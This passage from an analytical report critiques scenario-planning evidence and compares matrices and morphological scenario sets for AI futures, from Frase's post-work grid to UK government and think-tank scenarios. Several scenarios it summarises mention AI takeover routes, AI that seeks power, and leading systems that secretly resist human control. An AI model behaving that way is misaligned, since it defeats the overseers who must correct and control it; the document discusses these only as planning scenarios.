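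This is the best evidence that scenarios can improve decisions, but it comes from a laboratory game designed to reward switching strategies. If the old strategy had remained best, the same exercise might have led players to abandon it. A fuller test would include both kinds of game, because governments do not know in advance whether their current strategy will remain best.

Phadnis and colleagues could not check whether their experts' advice was good, because the investments were meant to serve the next 30 years, but they could see how it changed. After working with one scenario at the port, experts changed 62 judgements about investments that their group considered useful in that scenario. Of these, 39 (63%) became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For investments that the group considered wasteful, 48 of 70 changed judgements (69%) became less favourable, compared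 with 53% overall.

People do seem to move towards whatever suits the future they have just discussed. Part of this may be a wish to be consistent, because the experts filled in the survey after voting on the same investments. If the effect is real, it is a warning for wind-tunnelling, because officials who spend a morning discussing only the Express Train scenario may leave with a bias towards plans that suit it.

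The experts who were most certain at the outset changed their judgements least often. They changed about 36% at both the port and the state department, compared with 71% of all judgements at the port and 56% at the department. This is partly because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty can't become more favourable to it.

At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. They chose the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, in 65% of cases before using the scenarios and 50% afterwards. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. Support for the most flexible, allocating money to a type of infrastructure without naming projects, rose from 7% to 11%.

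The statistical tests treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than reported. The questionnaire also pointed out how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for. And flexibility is not always an advantage, since waiting to buy chips, for example, carries risk.

### The Shell story as evidence

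Many people who adopted scenario planning had heard about Shell but had not read any of these experiments. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, write that Wack's 1985 articles made Shell the model for other organisations. They suggest that managers may later have lost interest because they could not reproduce Shell's success.

Shell's experience is a single case, and nobody knows what the company would have done in 1973 without scenarios. Its warning also did not come from a two-axis grid, so the case does little to support the matrix even if scenarios deserve full credit.

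Some companies that used scenarios would have success stories even if the method had no effect. Phadnis and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning by 1981, or about 380 companies if the figure holds for the whole list. If one in a hundred of those companies foresaw a major shock by luck, about four would have a success story. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such accounts "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends studying failures instead. This makes the NASA leaders who rejected their planners' scenarios a useful case.

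Comparisons between companies provide only weak evidence of scenario planning's effects. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may simply have more time and money for such planning.

Much of the literature also comes from people with a stake in the method. Spaniol and Rowland quote two other researchers' complaint that most of it consists of "retrospective accounts of practising advocates". Their own complaint is that, for more than a decade, papers on scenario planning had opened by lamenting its weak theory or chaotic methods, then added another theory or classification, making the field harder to navigate. They suggest that researchers could either accept the variety as a strength or stop adding to it and run tests to decide which theories and methods to keep.

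The second course is better for anyone who has to choose a method, but progress has been slow. In 2026 Chermack and colleagues still found no standard, objective criteria for judging the quality of a scenario. Schoemaker, a co-author, had called the evidence for scenario planning "anecdotal" in 2004. The 2026 article refers to scenario planning's "proven advantages", citing Schoemaker's own 1993 paper and a 2023 review of earlier reviews.

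## Two-axis matrices of AI futures

None of these experiments used a matrix about advanced AI, but activists, investors, think tanks and international bodies have published several. Readers can judge them by the same tests as any other matrix, including whether the axes are outside forces, whether all four worlds could happen and whether the advice follows from the stories.

### Life after full automation

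Peter Frase drew an early two-axis matrix in *Four Futures* (2011), an essay for the American socialist magazine Jacobin on what might follow capitalism. He extrapolates automation until the economy needs no human labour. He explains that much writing on post-capitalist economies is about managing workers without bosses, and that assuming this problem away lets him examine others. In scenario-planning terms, he treats near-total automation as a predetermined element, while several later matrices treat how much work AI can do as a main uncertainty.

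The two remaining questions are whether the Earth can supply enough cheap energy and raw materials to give everyone a high standard of living, and whether people will share wealth as equals or live under an elite that controls it. Frase argues for this pair from theory rather than relying on a workshop vote. He links the first question to what Marxists call the economic base of a society and the second to the political order that rests on it.

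| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

In communism, machines make everything from cheap energy and recycled materials, and people do only the work they find fulfilling. Frase's model is *Star Trek*, where a "replicator" produces any object on demand. He still expects conflict. In his second example, a novel by Cory Doctorow, people compete for reputation points instead of money, and popular people easily become more popular. Frase concedes that "egalitarian" is a misnomer because this world has many hierarchies, though none outranks the others.

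Rentism has the same replicators, but companies own the patterns for making things, so anyone who wants a cup of Earl Grey must pay whoever holds the rights to it. These fees keep the owners rich without workers, but customers need an income to pay them, and few jobs are left. Frase finds four kinds of remaining jobs: inventing products, marketing them, suing people over them and guarding the owners' property. Machines could take over much of this work too. The owners as a group would gain from a tax that gave everyone an income, but each company would prefer the others to pay the tax.

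In the socialism scenario, nobody needs to work, but people cannot consume as much as they like. Everyone receives a wage as a right, which buys tradable permits to use a certain amount of energy and materials. Frase acknowledges that planned consumption was a notorious weakness of the Soviet Union. He attributes this to economists' lack of computing power and to officials' refusal to give up their privileges, so better computers would solve only part of the problem.

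Exterminism, a term Frase borrows from the historian E. P. Thompson, is the darkest world. Under capitalism, owners and workers have opposing interests but need each other. Once machines do the work, the owners no longer need the workers, and scarcity makes it expensive to support them. Frase argues that the elite is left with the option of killing the poor, because buying them off would encourage them to demand more, and retreating to guarded enclaves would leave them as a threat outside.

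The last step of this argument is the weakest. Frase gives reasons why neither alternative would be permanently safe for the elite, but that does not make mass murder likely. His point about bargaining power is much stronger. People whose labour nobody needs cannot win concessions by striking, and this would also be true in rentism, where the elite needs them only as customers.

Frase's book *Four Futures* (2016) gives each world a chapter. In the essay, he calls the four worlds ideal types, meaning deliberately simplified models, and says that both axes are scales with many points in between. In *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, he told the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, that he meant the worlds to exaggerate existing tendencies. He said that climate change, and the attempts of the rich to insulate themselves from it, had moved faster than he anticipated.

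His readers are on the left, and he wants them to push society towards equality. In the interview he suggests shorter working hours without a cut in pay, perhaps with a universal basic income. Because he hopes his readers can influence the political axis, his approach is closer to the French tradition of working towards a better future than to Shell's practice of testing plans against outside forces.

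Frase assumes that machines do what their owners want, so none of his worlds contains AI that pursues other aims. He also leaves out how quickly each world arrives. A society that loses its jobs over sixty years has time to build a welfare system, while one that loses them in five might not, but both could end up in the same quadrant of his grid.

### Jobs in 2030

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) has a much closer horizon. One axis is AI progress, which is either exponential or incremental. The other is whether the skills that workers need in an AI-driven economy are widespread or limited. The Forum wrote the report for businesses and drew on workshops with companies' chief strategy officers.

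To support this pair, the Forum cites a survey in which chief strategy officers named the trends that would most affect business over five years. 72% named the commercialization of AI and other new technologies, and 24% named talent shortages and workforce transformation. These figures show how important the officers thought the trends were, but a critical uncertainty must also be highly uncertain, which the figures don't measure.

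The four worlds are:

- Supercharged Progress (exponential progress, widespread skills): global growth approaches double digits, many occupations disappear, and some workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees".
- The Age of Displacement (exponential progress, limited skills): automation is cheaper than retraining, and machines do more than half of all tasks, up from 22% in 2025. Unemployment soars while tax revenue shrinks.
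- Co-Pilot Economy (incremental progress, widespread skills): the "AI bubble" bursts, and people use AI to help with their work.
- Stalled Progress (incremental progress, limited skills): companies automate routine work because they cannot find skilled staff, but only a few see large gains.

Even in Supercharged Progress, the good corner of the matrix, wages fall sharply across most sectors and job displacement is common everywhere. The Forum's scenario therefore implies that widespread skills would protect employment more than pay.

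Skills are also a doubtful axis because hardly anyone would prefer a workforce without them. The skills of a country's workforce are mostly outside a single company's control, but a labour ministry should not use this axis, because skills depend partly on the government's own education policy.

A company would also struggle to tell which scenario it was in. The Forum lists eight indicators with their current values. For AI progress, it uses the five best models' average score on MMMU, a test of questions about text and images across many academic subjects. That average was already 84.2 out of 100, which leaves so little room to rise that fast and slow progress could produce almost the same score by 2030. For AI skills, the Forum notes that no standard global measure exists. Unemployment (5%) and the share of businesses scaling up AI agents (23%) are better indicators, although they track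 the consequences of the two uncertainties more than the uncertainties themselves.

The fast pole also excludes AGI. In Supercharged Progress, breakthroughs have drastically shortened the time until AGI, which means it has still not arrived in 2030. The grid therefore leaves out AI that does nearly all cognitive work. This omission matters because learning to direct AI agents is useful only while the agents need direction. If AI became better at that too, a skilled workforce would fare little better than an unskilled one, and the second axis would no longer matter. The slow pole is questionable as well, since AI progress during 2026 has been far from incremental.

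The Forum ends by recommending nine "no-regret" strategies. A company could have adopted some of them without any scenarios, such as starting with small experiments and scaling what works. Another is to invest in collaboration between people and AI, but in The Age of Displacement, opportunities for people and AI to complement each other disappear by 2030. A company in that world might still want staff who can oversee its AI, as the Forum recommends, but much of its investment in joint workflows could be wasted. Testing the nine strategies against each scenario, as in wind-tunnelling, would have exposed this conflict.

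### Who profits from the models

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) uses two axes to predict which companies will make money from AI. Gahntz, an adviser at the Economic Democracy Fund and a fellow at Mozilla, wrote it in a personal capacity for European policymakers. One axis is commoditization, or how far customers can treat rival AI models as interchangeable. The other is how much capital a company needs to build a competitive model.

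| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: models resemble medicines whose patents have expired | Brent Crude AI: models resemble oil, which is all much the same but costly to extract |
| **Models are not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in different fields | Big AI: each generation needs more money, and the largest technology companies dominate |

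In the Generic AI scenario, Europe's lack of leading AI developers no longer matters much, because the profits move to applications and distribution. In Brent Crude AI, European companies can build applications on other companies' models. Specialized Frontiers suits Europe best, because its industrial companies could use their own data to build models for their fields. In Big AI, Europe can do little more than manage its dependence. Gahntz adds that only Big AI fits the assumptions behind the very high valuations of the leading AI companies.

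Three of the corners are easy to understand, but Specialized Frontiers does not quite match its label. Gahntz writes that general-purpose models become "largely interchangeable" there, and that lasting advantages exist only in particular domains. This puts general-purpose models at the opposite pole from specialised ones, which may be a sign that the axes are correlated. If building a model costs little, many companies can copy a good one, so it takes something extra, such as private data, to keep models distinct. The scenario includes such a factor, but whether the world has reached this corner depends on which models are considered.

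Neither axis represents the pace of AI progress, although it affects the scenarios. In Big AI, making models larger keeps improving them, while in Specialized Frontiers, scale no longer determines who leads. Rapid general progress appears in only one part of the grid, where it is tied to a conclusion about market power. The axes also don't determine how many people AI puts out of work, since any of the four markets could sell systems that assist workers or replace them.

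According to Gahntz, suppliers of chips and computing power win in every scenario. That result depends on the axes leaving out the possibility of a cheaper kind of chip or a glut of data centres, either of which could hurt the suppliers whatever happened to the models.

Gahntz's policy advice is more specific than the Forum's. Gahntz wants governments to require interoperability, make it easier to switch cloud providers, use public procurement strategically and attach conditions to public spending on AI. Gahntz calls these no-regret policies but recommends them for "all or most" of the worlds, a weaker standard than usual. It is fair to call the proposals on switching and lock-in no-regret, because they resemble the contract rule that helped the mid-sized country in all four of its worlds.

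*Four Futures*, by the American venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, is a similar matrix. Its axes are the speed of progress towards self-improving AI and the openness of the strongest models. At the fast end of the speed axis, AI reaches runaway self-improvement within a few years; at the slow end, one or more plateaus delay it by a decade or longer.

USV's axes, the pace of progress and whether models are open or closed, are almost the same as the mid-sized country's capability and control, but its scenarios are about investments. When progress is fast and models are closed, nearly all the value goes to a few model developers and their suppliers of energy and hardware. Slower progress leaves gaps for specialised models if the ecosystem is closed and for applications if it is open. When progress is fast and models are open, many highly capable models transact with one another, and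 USV suggests that they might pay each other in cryptocurrency. The country's officials called roughly the same quadrant "dispersed takeoff" and worried about criminals with powerful AI.

The focal question also affects what each end of an axis means. USV counts the ecosystem as open if freely available models are nearly as good as closed ones, or if many closed models of similar quality compete. An investor can group these cases because model developers earn little in both, but a security official would need to separate them because only freely available models let anyone run a copy without the developer's supervision.

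USV admits that the framework is oversimplified and says its team uses it to ask what would have to happen for each kind of business to do well, which is a reasonable use. USV also names several of its own portfolio companies as fitting the fast, closed world, so readers have reason not to treat the matrix as disinterested investment advice.

### Government priorities as axes

The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, made a matrix for governments. Its axes are how much priority a system of global governance gives to "safety and responsibility" and to "inclusion and access". The OECD chose these aims to reflect the main strands of the global debate on AI policy. One world achieves both aims, one achieves neither, and each of the other two pursues one aim at the expense of the other.

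The OECD used the scenarios to structure a day-and-a-half meeting of its Global Strategy Group. Governments, including some from outside the organisation, discussed global AI governance with business and trade union representatives. The members then considered what the scenarios meant for the OECD itself. Scenarios from the OECD's expert group on AI futures were a key input. The group had examined more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy imperatives in its first year (OECD, 2025), so the two axes left out much detail.

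Both axes break the rule against including the planner's own choices, because the people at the meeting help decide how much priority global governance gives to safety and to access. They would presumably also all choose the world that achieves both.

The matrix is more useful for arguing about trade-offs. Strict controls on powerful models might make them safer but leave poorer countries without access, and a delegate who supports the controls has to address that trade-off in one of the mixed worlds. The matrix cannot show whether any set of rules would keep advanced AI safe, because it is built on the assumption that the right priorities can secure safety.

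### Power between states after AGI

Few matrices are specifically about AGI or superintelligence. Besides USV's, which has self-improving AI at one end of an axis, the clearest examples are two US studies of power relations between countries, both of which have more than four scenarios.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper for American policymakers, presents eight scenarios, formed by one axis with two positions and another with four. The scenarios are set in the long run, with no particular year, and assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative.

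| | The United States gains power | Its adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues began with published work on AI and geopolitics, drafted scenarios, and interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers to test and revise them. Interviewees regularly named centralization as important to the outcome. They also resisted a simple choice between America winning and losing, so the second axis has four positions. The team looked for the outcomes with the largest effects, including improbable ones. They warn that their interviewees were mainly AI experts, who may have had blind spots about other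 subjects.

In the first scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies then restrict access to chips, agree on common rules and adopt the technology faster than their rivals, so their lead grows. Pavel and colleagues follow this story with the assumptions it depends on. One is that being ahead in AI brings a geopolitical advantage at all, which they say is unclear because a country that copies quickly might get most of the benefits. In another scenario, Cold War 2, China reaches rough parity, and both powers race ahead because each fears letting the other gain an edge.

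The paper describes its axes as "not fully independent". Centralization affects who gains power, but states also affect centralization, for instance through export controls on chips. A larger difficulty is that the second axis consists of outcomes. Putting an outcome on an axis usually hides its causes, but here it has some benefit, because the writer must explain how similar races between several developers could either strengthen or weaken the United States.

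Pavel and colleagues describe centralization as a crucial determinant of the geopolitical outcome, but their grid cannot support this claim. It pairs each outcome with both levels of centralization, so it would look the same if centralization had no influence. They support the claim with the interviews and the reasoning within each story.

In their first scenario, Pavel and colleagues assume that developers can make AGI reliable and keep its behaviour in line with human priorities. They call this a significant assumption, note that researchers are still debating it, and say that it is independent of their assumptions about geopolitics and markets. Alignment therefore meets the two-by-two method's criteria for an axis. Pavel and colleagues instead vary it from scenario to scenario, so a reader cannot easily separate its effect from that of centralization.

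This grid barely covers the mid-sized country's problem. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries all gain power over the rest of the world, but fold it into the first two columns, reasoning that one side usually gains more than the other. For a country outside both camps, the gap between the great powers and everyone else could matter more than which great power is slightly ahead.

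The RAND team makes no specific policy recommendations. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, make many. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser to President Biden, and he and Tal Feldman wrote the article for the journal Foreign Affairs. They ask three questions:

- Will AI reach superintelligence, far surpassing people and improving itself, or remain "bounded and jagged", with limits and uneven abilities?
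- Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and imitating it?

Each of the three questions has two answers, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. Comparing the four worlds with superintelligence shows how much the advice depends on the answers to the other two questions.

| If AI reaches superintelligence | China races | China does not race |
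|---|---|---|
| **Catching up is hard** | Consider a state-led crash programme, tighten export controls as far as possible and seek mutual restraint | Protect the lead, slow down where safety requires it and share access selectively with allies |
| **Catching up is easy** | Race defensively, and prepare for attacks by states and groups that obtain the technology | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences and spread American systems abroad |

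With only two axes, the advice in either row would have to apply whether or not China races. The third axis separates the case for a crash programme from the case for a measured pace. In the fifth world, where superintelligence is out of reach, catching up is hard and China races, Sullivan and Feldman still recommend spending on research, but not at emergency levels.

They also recognise that the axes affect one another. Whether China races depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing, and American export controls can make it harder for China to catch up. If the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, they expect China to start racing "overnight".

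That last link makes two of the eight worlds less likely. If each question had even odds and the answers were independent, every world would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If China instead raced in 90% of superintelligence worlds, the two in which it holds back would each have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the other two superintelligence worlds would each have 0.225. Advice for a world in which America leads unchallenged might still be useful, but it would apply to a short period before China changed course.

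Unlike many scenario planners, Sullivan and Feldman encourage policymakers to assign probabilities along each of their three axes. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, they advise policymakers to choose a base case and then stress-test their policies against more dangerous worlds. Some priorities hold in most of the eight worlds, including computing power, energy, skilled people, manufacturing and alliances. Loss of control over AI appears mainly in the superintelligence worlds, as a danger to manage rather than as an axis.

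### Futures placed on a chart

People who write about AI safety have also produced collections of futures that resemble matrices. Globaïa's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* plots 26 ways people and AI might coexist, along with eight routes to an AI takeover. One axis measures how much control people keep and the other how well they fare. Both are judgements about outcomes, and Globaïa uses them to arrange futures rather than generate them.

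A team that crosses two axes has to account for every corner, but a chart of existing scenarios can have an empty corner simply because nobody thought of a scenario to put there. Such a chart can also reveal patterns. Globaïa, for example, found that most of its futures involve people surrendering control. That pattern describes the collection and doesn't measure how likely those futures are, since the chart gives far-fetched and likely futures the same kind of dot.

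The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* displays five scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, although its researchers did not generate them by crossing those two variables. The forum post *60+ Possible Futures* has no axes. It sorts futures into categories, starting with those in which people prevent AGI, and its author offers to add any distinct suggestion that seems to have at least a 0.01% chance of happening. Such a list can include strange possibilities that don't fit two variables, but sixty futures are too many for a cabinet office to test a plan against.

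### Common axes and missing ones

In the table, a dash means that the outline of the matrix sets no year or period.

| Matrix | Axes | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Frase | Abundance or scarcity; equality or hierarchy | – |
| World Economic Forum | Exponential or incremental AI progress; widespread or limited AI skills | 2030 |
| Gahntz | Interchangeable or distinct models; low or high capital needs | – |
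| USV | Fast or slow progress towards self-improving AI; open or closed ecosystem | A few years, or a decade or more |
| OECD | Priority for safety and responsibility; priority for inclusion and access | – |
| Pavel and colleagues | One leading developer or several; four geopolitical outcomes | Long run |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence or a plateau; easy or hard to catch up; China races or does not | – |

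The most common uncertainty is who will be able to build or control the strongest AI. It appears in four of the seven matrices, as the cost of entry, the openness of the ecosystem, the number of leading developers or the ease of catching up. The pace or limit of AI progress is an axis in three of them. Frase and the RAND team instead assume very capable AI.

Only Frase asks how people will divide what the machines produce. The Forum's scenarios include plenty of inequality, but it results from AI progress and skills, so the scenarios do not show what would happen if a society with the same technology shared its income differently. A government concerned with livelihoods would learn more from combining the two matrices than from either alone.

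None of the seven matrices has an axis for alignment. The OECD's comes closest, but its safety axis is about government priorities, and governments could prioritise safety and still fail to make AI do what its developers intend. The omission may be partly because alignment makes an awkward axis. Almost nobody would prefer the misaligned pole, and if a superintelligent system ignored human aims, other uncertainties, such as whether workers had AI skills or models were interchangeable, would matter little. A team could first ask whether people can keep advanced AI under control, then draw a matrix of two other uncertainties only for the futures in which they can.

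## AI scenario sets built from more than two uncertainties

A planning team that cares about alignment, job losses and rivalry between the great powers can consider all three with morphological analysis, which works with many uncertainties at once. A two-by-two grid would force the team to drop one. A British government office and a European think tank have each used morphological analysis to build five AI scenarios, one starting from 32 combinations and the other from 512.

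### How morphological analysis works

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, give examples from some 80 published articles, on subjects from engineering design to creative writing. The procedure that Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, describes comes down to six steps:

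1. Choose the uncertainties that matter most.
2. List the possible states of each one.
3. Form every combination that takes one state from each uncertainty.
4. Compare the states in pairs, asking whether both could hold in the same world.
5. Delete every combination that contains a rejected pair.
6. Explore the rest by fixing one state and seeing which others remain possible.

A two-by-two matrix combines two uncertainties with two states each, which gives four scenarios. Suppose a team instead lists three states for AI capability (progress slows, continues or takes off), two for adoption (narrow or wide) and two for job losses (light or heavy). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. If the team decides that slow progress rules out heavy job losses, it deletes two of them, one with narrow adoption and one with wide, and ten remain.

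Checking pairs of states takes less work than checking whole combinations because the number of pairs grows much more slowly. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) calculates that nine uncertainties with four states each produce 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs of states to check.

Checking pairs of states instead of whole combinations saves less work when the uncertainties are yes-or-no. With n uncertainties, there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of uncertainties and four pairs of states for each, which makes 2n(n − 1) checks. Nine uncertainties need 144 checks, compared with 512 combinations. Five need 40 checks but have only 32 combinations, so a team might as well read through all the combinations.

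A team can reject a pair for three kinds of reason. The first is that its two parts logically contradict each other. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters in the 1990s, for example, the option of building only in the largest cities contradicted the option of giving everyone shelter of the same quality. The second is that the pair conflicts with what people know about the world, such as a plan to deal with earthquakes by preventing them. The third is that the team finds the result undesirable or unreasonable. Ritchey says that planners must use this third kind with care and label it clearly. It is especially risky in scenario work, because a future that planners dislike may still be possible.

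Planners can also reject too many combinations. Suppose the team with 12 combinations decides that slow progress rules out wide adoption and also rules out heavy job losses. Wide adoption and heavy job losses will then tend to appear together, since both require continued progress. If the team also rejects narrow adoption with heavy job losses because the two don't usually go together, it counts the same link twice. It also deletes a believable world in which a few very large employers use highly capable AI to replace most of their staff. Ritchey warns that such double constraints can exclude possible combinations.

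### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI early and on a large scale. They used 14 uncertainties, four with four states and ten with three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to read through, so they used a survey, which received 79 responses on how likely each state was and 42 on how large its impact would be. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs of states, they averaged the ratings for each of the remaining 1,120 pairs and used an algorithm to group pairs with similar ratings.

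The result was four scenarios, the same number that a matrix gives. The user, not the algorithm, sets the number of groups.

Grouping by ratings also puts together states that are about equally likely and equally serious, whether or not one would lead to another. The mildest scenario, "Balancing Act", combines weak AI with a wait of more than 40 years for advanced systems. The most severe, "Emergence", combines a fast takeoff with an arms race and AI that seeks power. Respondents rated the impact of a fast takeoff at 0.88 out of 1 and that of international cooperation at 0.13, so the algorithm was unlikely to put them in the same scenario. The procedure therefore tends to hide the scenario of a fast takeoff under international cooperation, which a government would have good reason to want.

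### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Officials, rather than an algorithm, developed the scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). They did so quickly in 2023, to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. They merged 27 smaller uncertainties, such as how much computing power would be available, into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each of the five, they wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030. The office calls this "unrealistically binary" but says it needed the simplification to reach a manageable number of scenarios.

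Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. After the vote, the team restored detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| 2023 set | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
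|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Access** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Safety** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Use** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Global cooperation** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The set holds more than a matrix could. On a grid of capability and access, AI Disrupts the Workforce and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge would fall in the same quadrant, since in both a few actors control highly capable systems, but they raise different problems. In the first, technology companies' specialised systems automate jobs and the public turns against them. In the second, people come to depend on a system so general that nobody can test it for every use.

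The pruning can depend on very few judgements, even though it looks rigorous. Rejecting one pair of outcomes removes a quarter of all combinations, or 8 of 32. If the five uncertainties were placed in a row and no two neighbours could both be high, that rule would reject four pairs and leave 13 combinations. The office may have rejected quite different pairs, but anyone who disagreed with one or two of its rejections could have ended up with a noticeably different shortlist.

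The vote allowed even more choice, since five scenarios can be chosen from thirteen candidates in 1,287 ways. Experts wanted diversity, but voting for individual scenarios is an awkward way to get it because diversity is a property of the whole set. If most voters find the same kind of disaster most interesting, several versions of it can win.

Half of the original 32 combinations had high global cooperation, yet none of the final five scenarios scores above 3 for it. This was partly deliberate, because the office wanted difficult conditions for testing policies. It left out largely benign futures and assumed that the UK government would introduce no new policies. Wanting difficult conditions is sensible for a stress test, but it is unrelated to whether a combination is coherent.

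### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, uses the same six uncertainties that the mid-sized country's team scored. The additional one is labour displacement, which the office separated from adoption in response to reviewers' comments, because how widely people use AI does not determine what happens to their jobs.

Each of the six uncertainties now has a five-point scale, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, or 2⁶ = 64 if a team uses only the endpoints. The office reports no new elimination or vote. It rewrote all five scenarios, but four descend from the 2023 set, so the earlier experts' choices still shape the new set. The fifth, Augmented Growth, was included to better balance risks and opportunities.

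| Progress by 2030 | Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Slows | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Takes off | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

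The scores are relative to what the office thinks plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of 2026. AI at that level outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. At 3, it matches most people at most of them, and at 5 it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

Grouping the scenarios under three capability trajectories makes the set easier to read, but it also makes capability the main axis. Each trajectory has only one or two scenarios to cover the other five uncertainties. Takeoff has only one, in which the United States controls the leading systems, those systems secretly resist human control, and relations between the powers are as tense as in the Cold War. If each of the other five uncertainties had two possible outcomes, there would be 2⁵ = 32 kinds of takeoff, including some with secure AI or close cooperation.

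Two scenarios in the 2023 set had the highest capability score. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, anyone could obtain the strongest models, while in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a few companies controlled them. The office merged the two because their themes overlapped, and the merged version is closer to the concentrated case. The mid-sized country would find no scenario in the new set that resembles dispersed takeoff.

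The merger also removed the combination of high capability and low use found in Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had a capability of 5 and a use of 2. The office acknowledges that its new scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, although law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low.

Checking pairs also handles the order of events poorly, because a combination that is unlikely to last can still be an important stage on the way to another. Low security with high cooperation is an example. The office notes that poor security could push governments to cooperate, as happens in Augmented Growth, where dangerous incidents lead to shared safety standards. A check of pairs might still reject the combination, because the office also notes that poor cooperation would probably weaken security, as countries would race ahead or follow conflicting standards.

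### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose morphological analysis for its 2025 scenarios because the method can handle more than two axes. Its researchers began with 25 uncertainties, which they call parameters, that could alter major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. They cut these to nine with a filter they call causal independence.

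The filter keeps parameters from the middle of a causal chain. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, which would make it harder to build AI that automates AI research. Automated research would lead to more autonomous AI, which could put people out of work. The centre kept automated research but dropped the blockade as "upstream", because it matters largely through its effects on other parameters. It also dropped job loss as "downstream", because job loss largely follows from other parameters. The published lists give ten upstream and three downstream parameters. Together with the nine that were kept, these account for 22 of the 25.

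The nine that remain are yes-or-no questions about whether:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps;
- AI can make AI research at least three times as fast;
- safeguards prevent large-scale misuse;
- a known method keeps AI aligned even when people can no longer judge its work;
- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one;
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors;
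- anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations;
- the American and Chinese governments both run very large projects to win an AI race;
- at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI.

These are much more precise than axes such as "open" and "closed", and two people could usually agree on whether each one had happened. Ritchey counts this precision among the method's benefits, because a team quickly notices vague concepts when it has to check them against one another.

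But the nine are not causally independent, and the centre claims only to have made them as independent as possible. It says that powerful downloadable models make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead, and that a large American lead could reduce the pressure for an arms race. The filter removes duplication but leaves causal links like these in place. Ritchey would be wary of applying it too strictly. He warns against "enslavement to orthogonality", an insistence on parameters that do not overlap, because in policy questions the overlaps often reveal the conflicts.

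Job loss is a good test of this disagreement because the British office listed it separately and the centre removed it. The office has the better case. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but labour displacement is 2 in Augmented Growth, where employers mostly use AI to help staff, and 4 in Transformation Economy, where they mostly use it to replace them. Job loss makes a poor axis for a matrix, but a longer list can include both job loss and its causes.

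### Two exclusion rules

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The centre's researchers went through pairs and triples of answers and removed those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Two of their four published rules concern worlds where AI has not sped up AI research.

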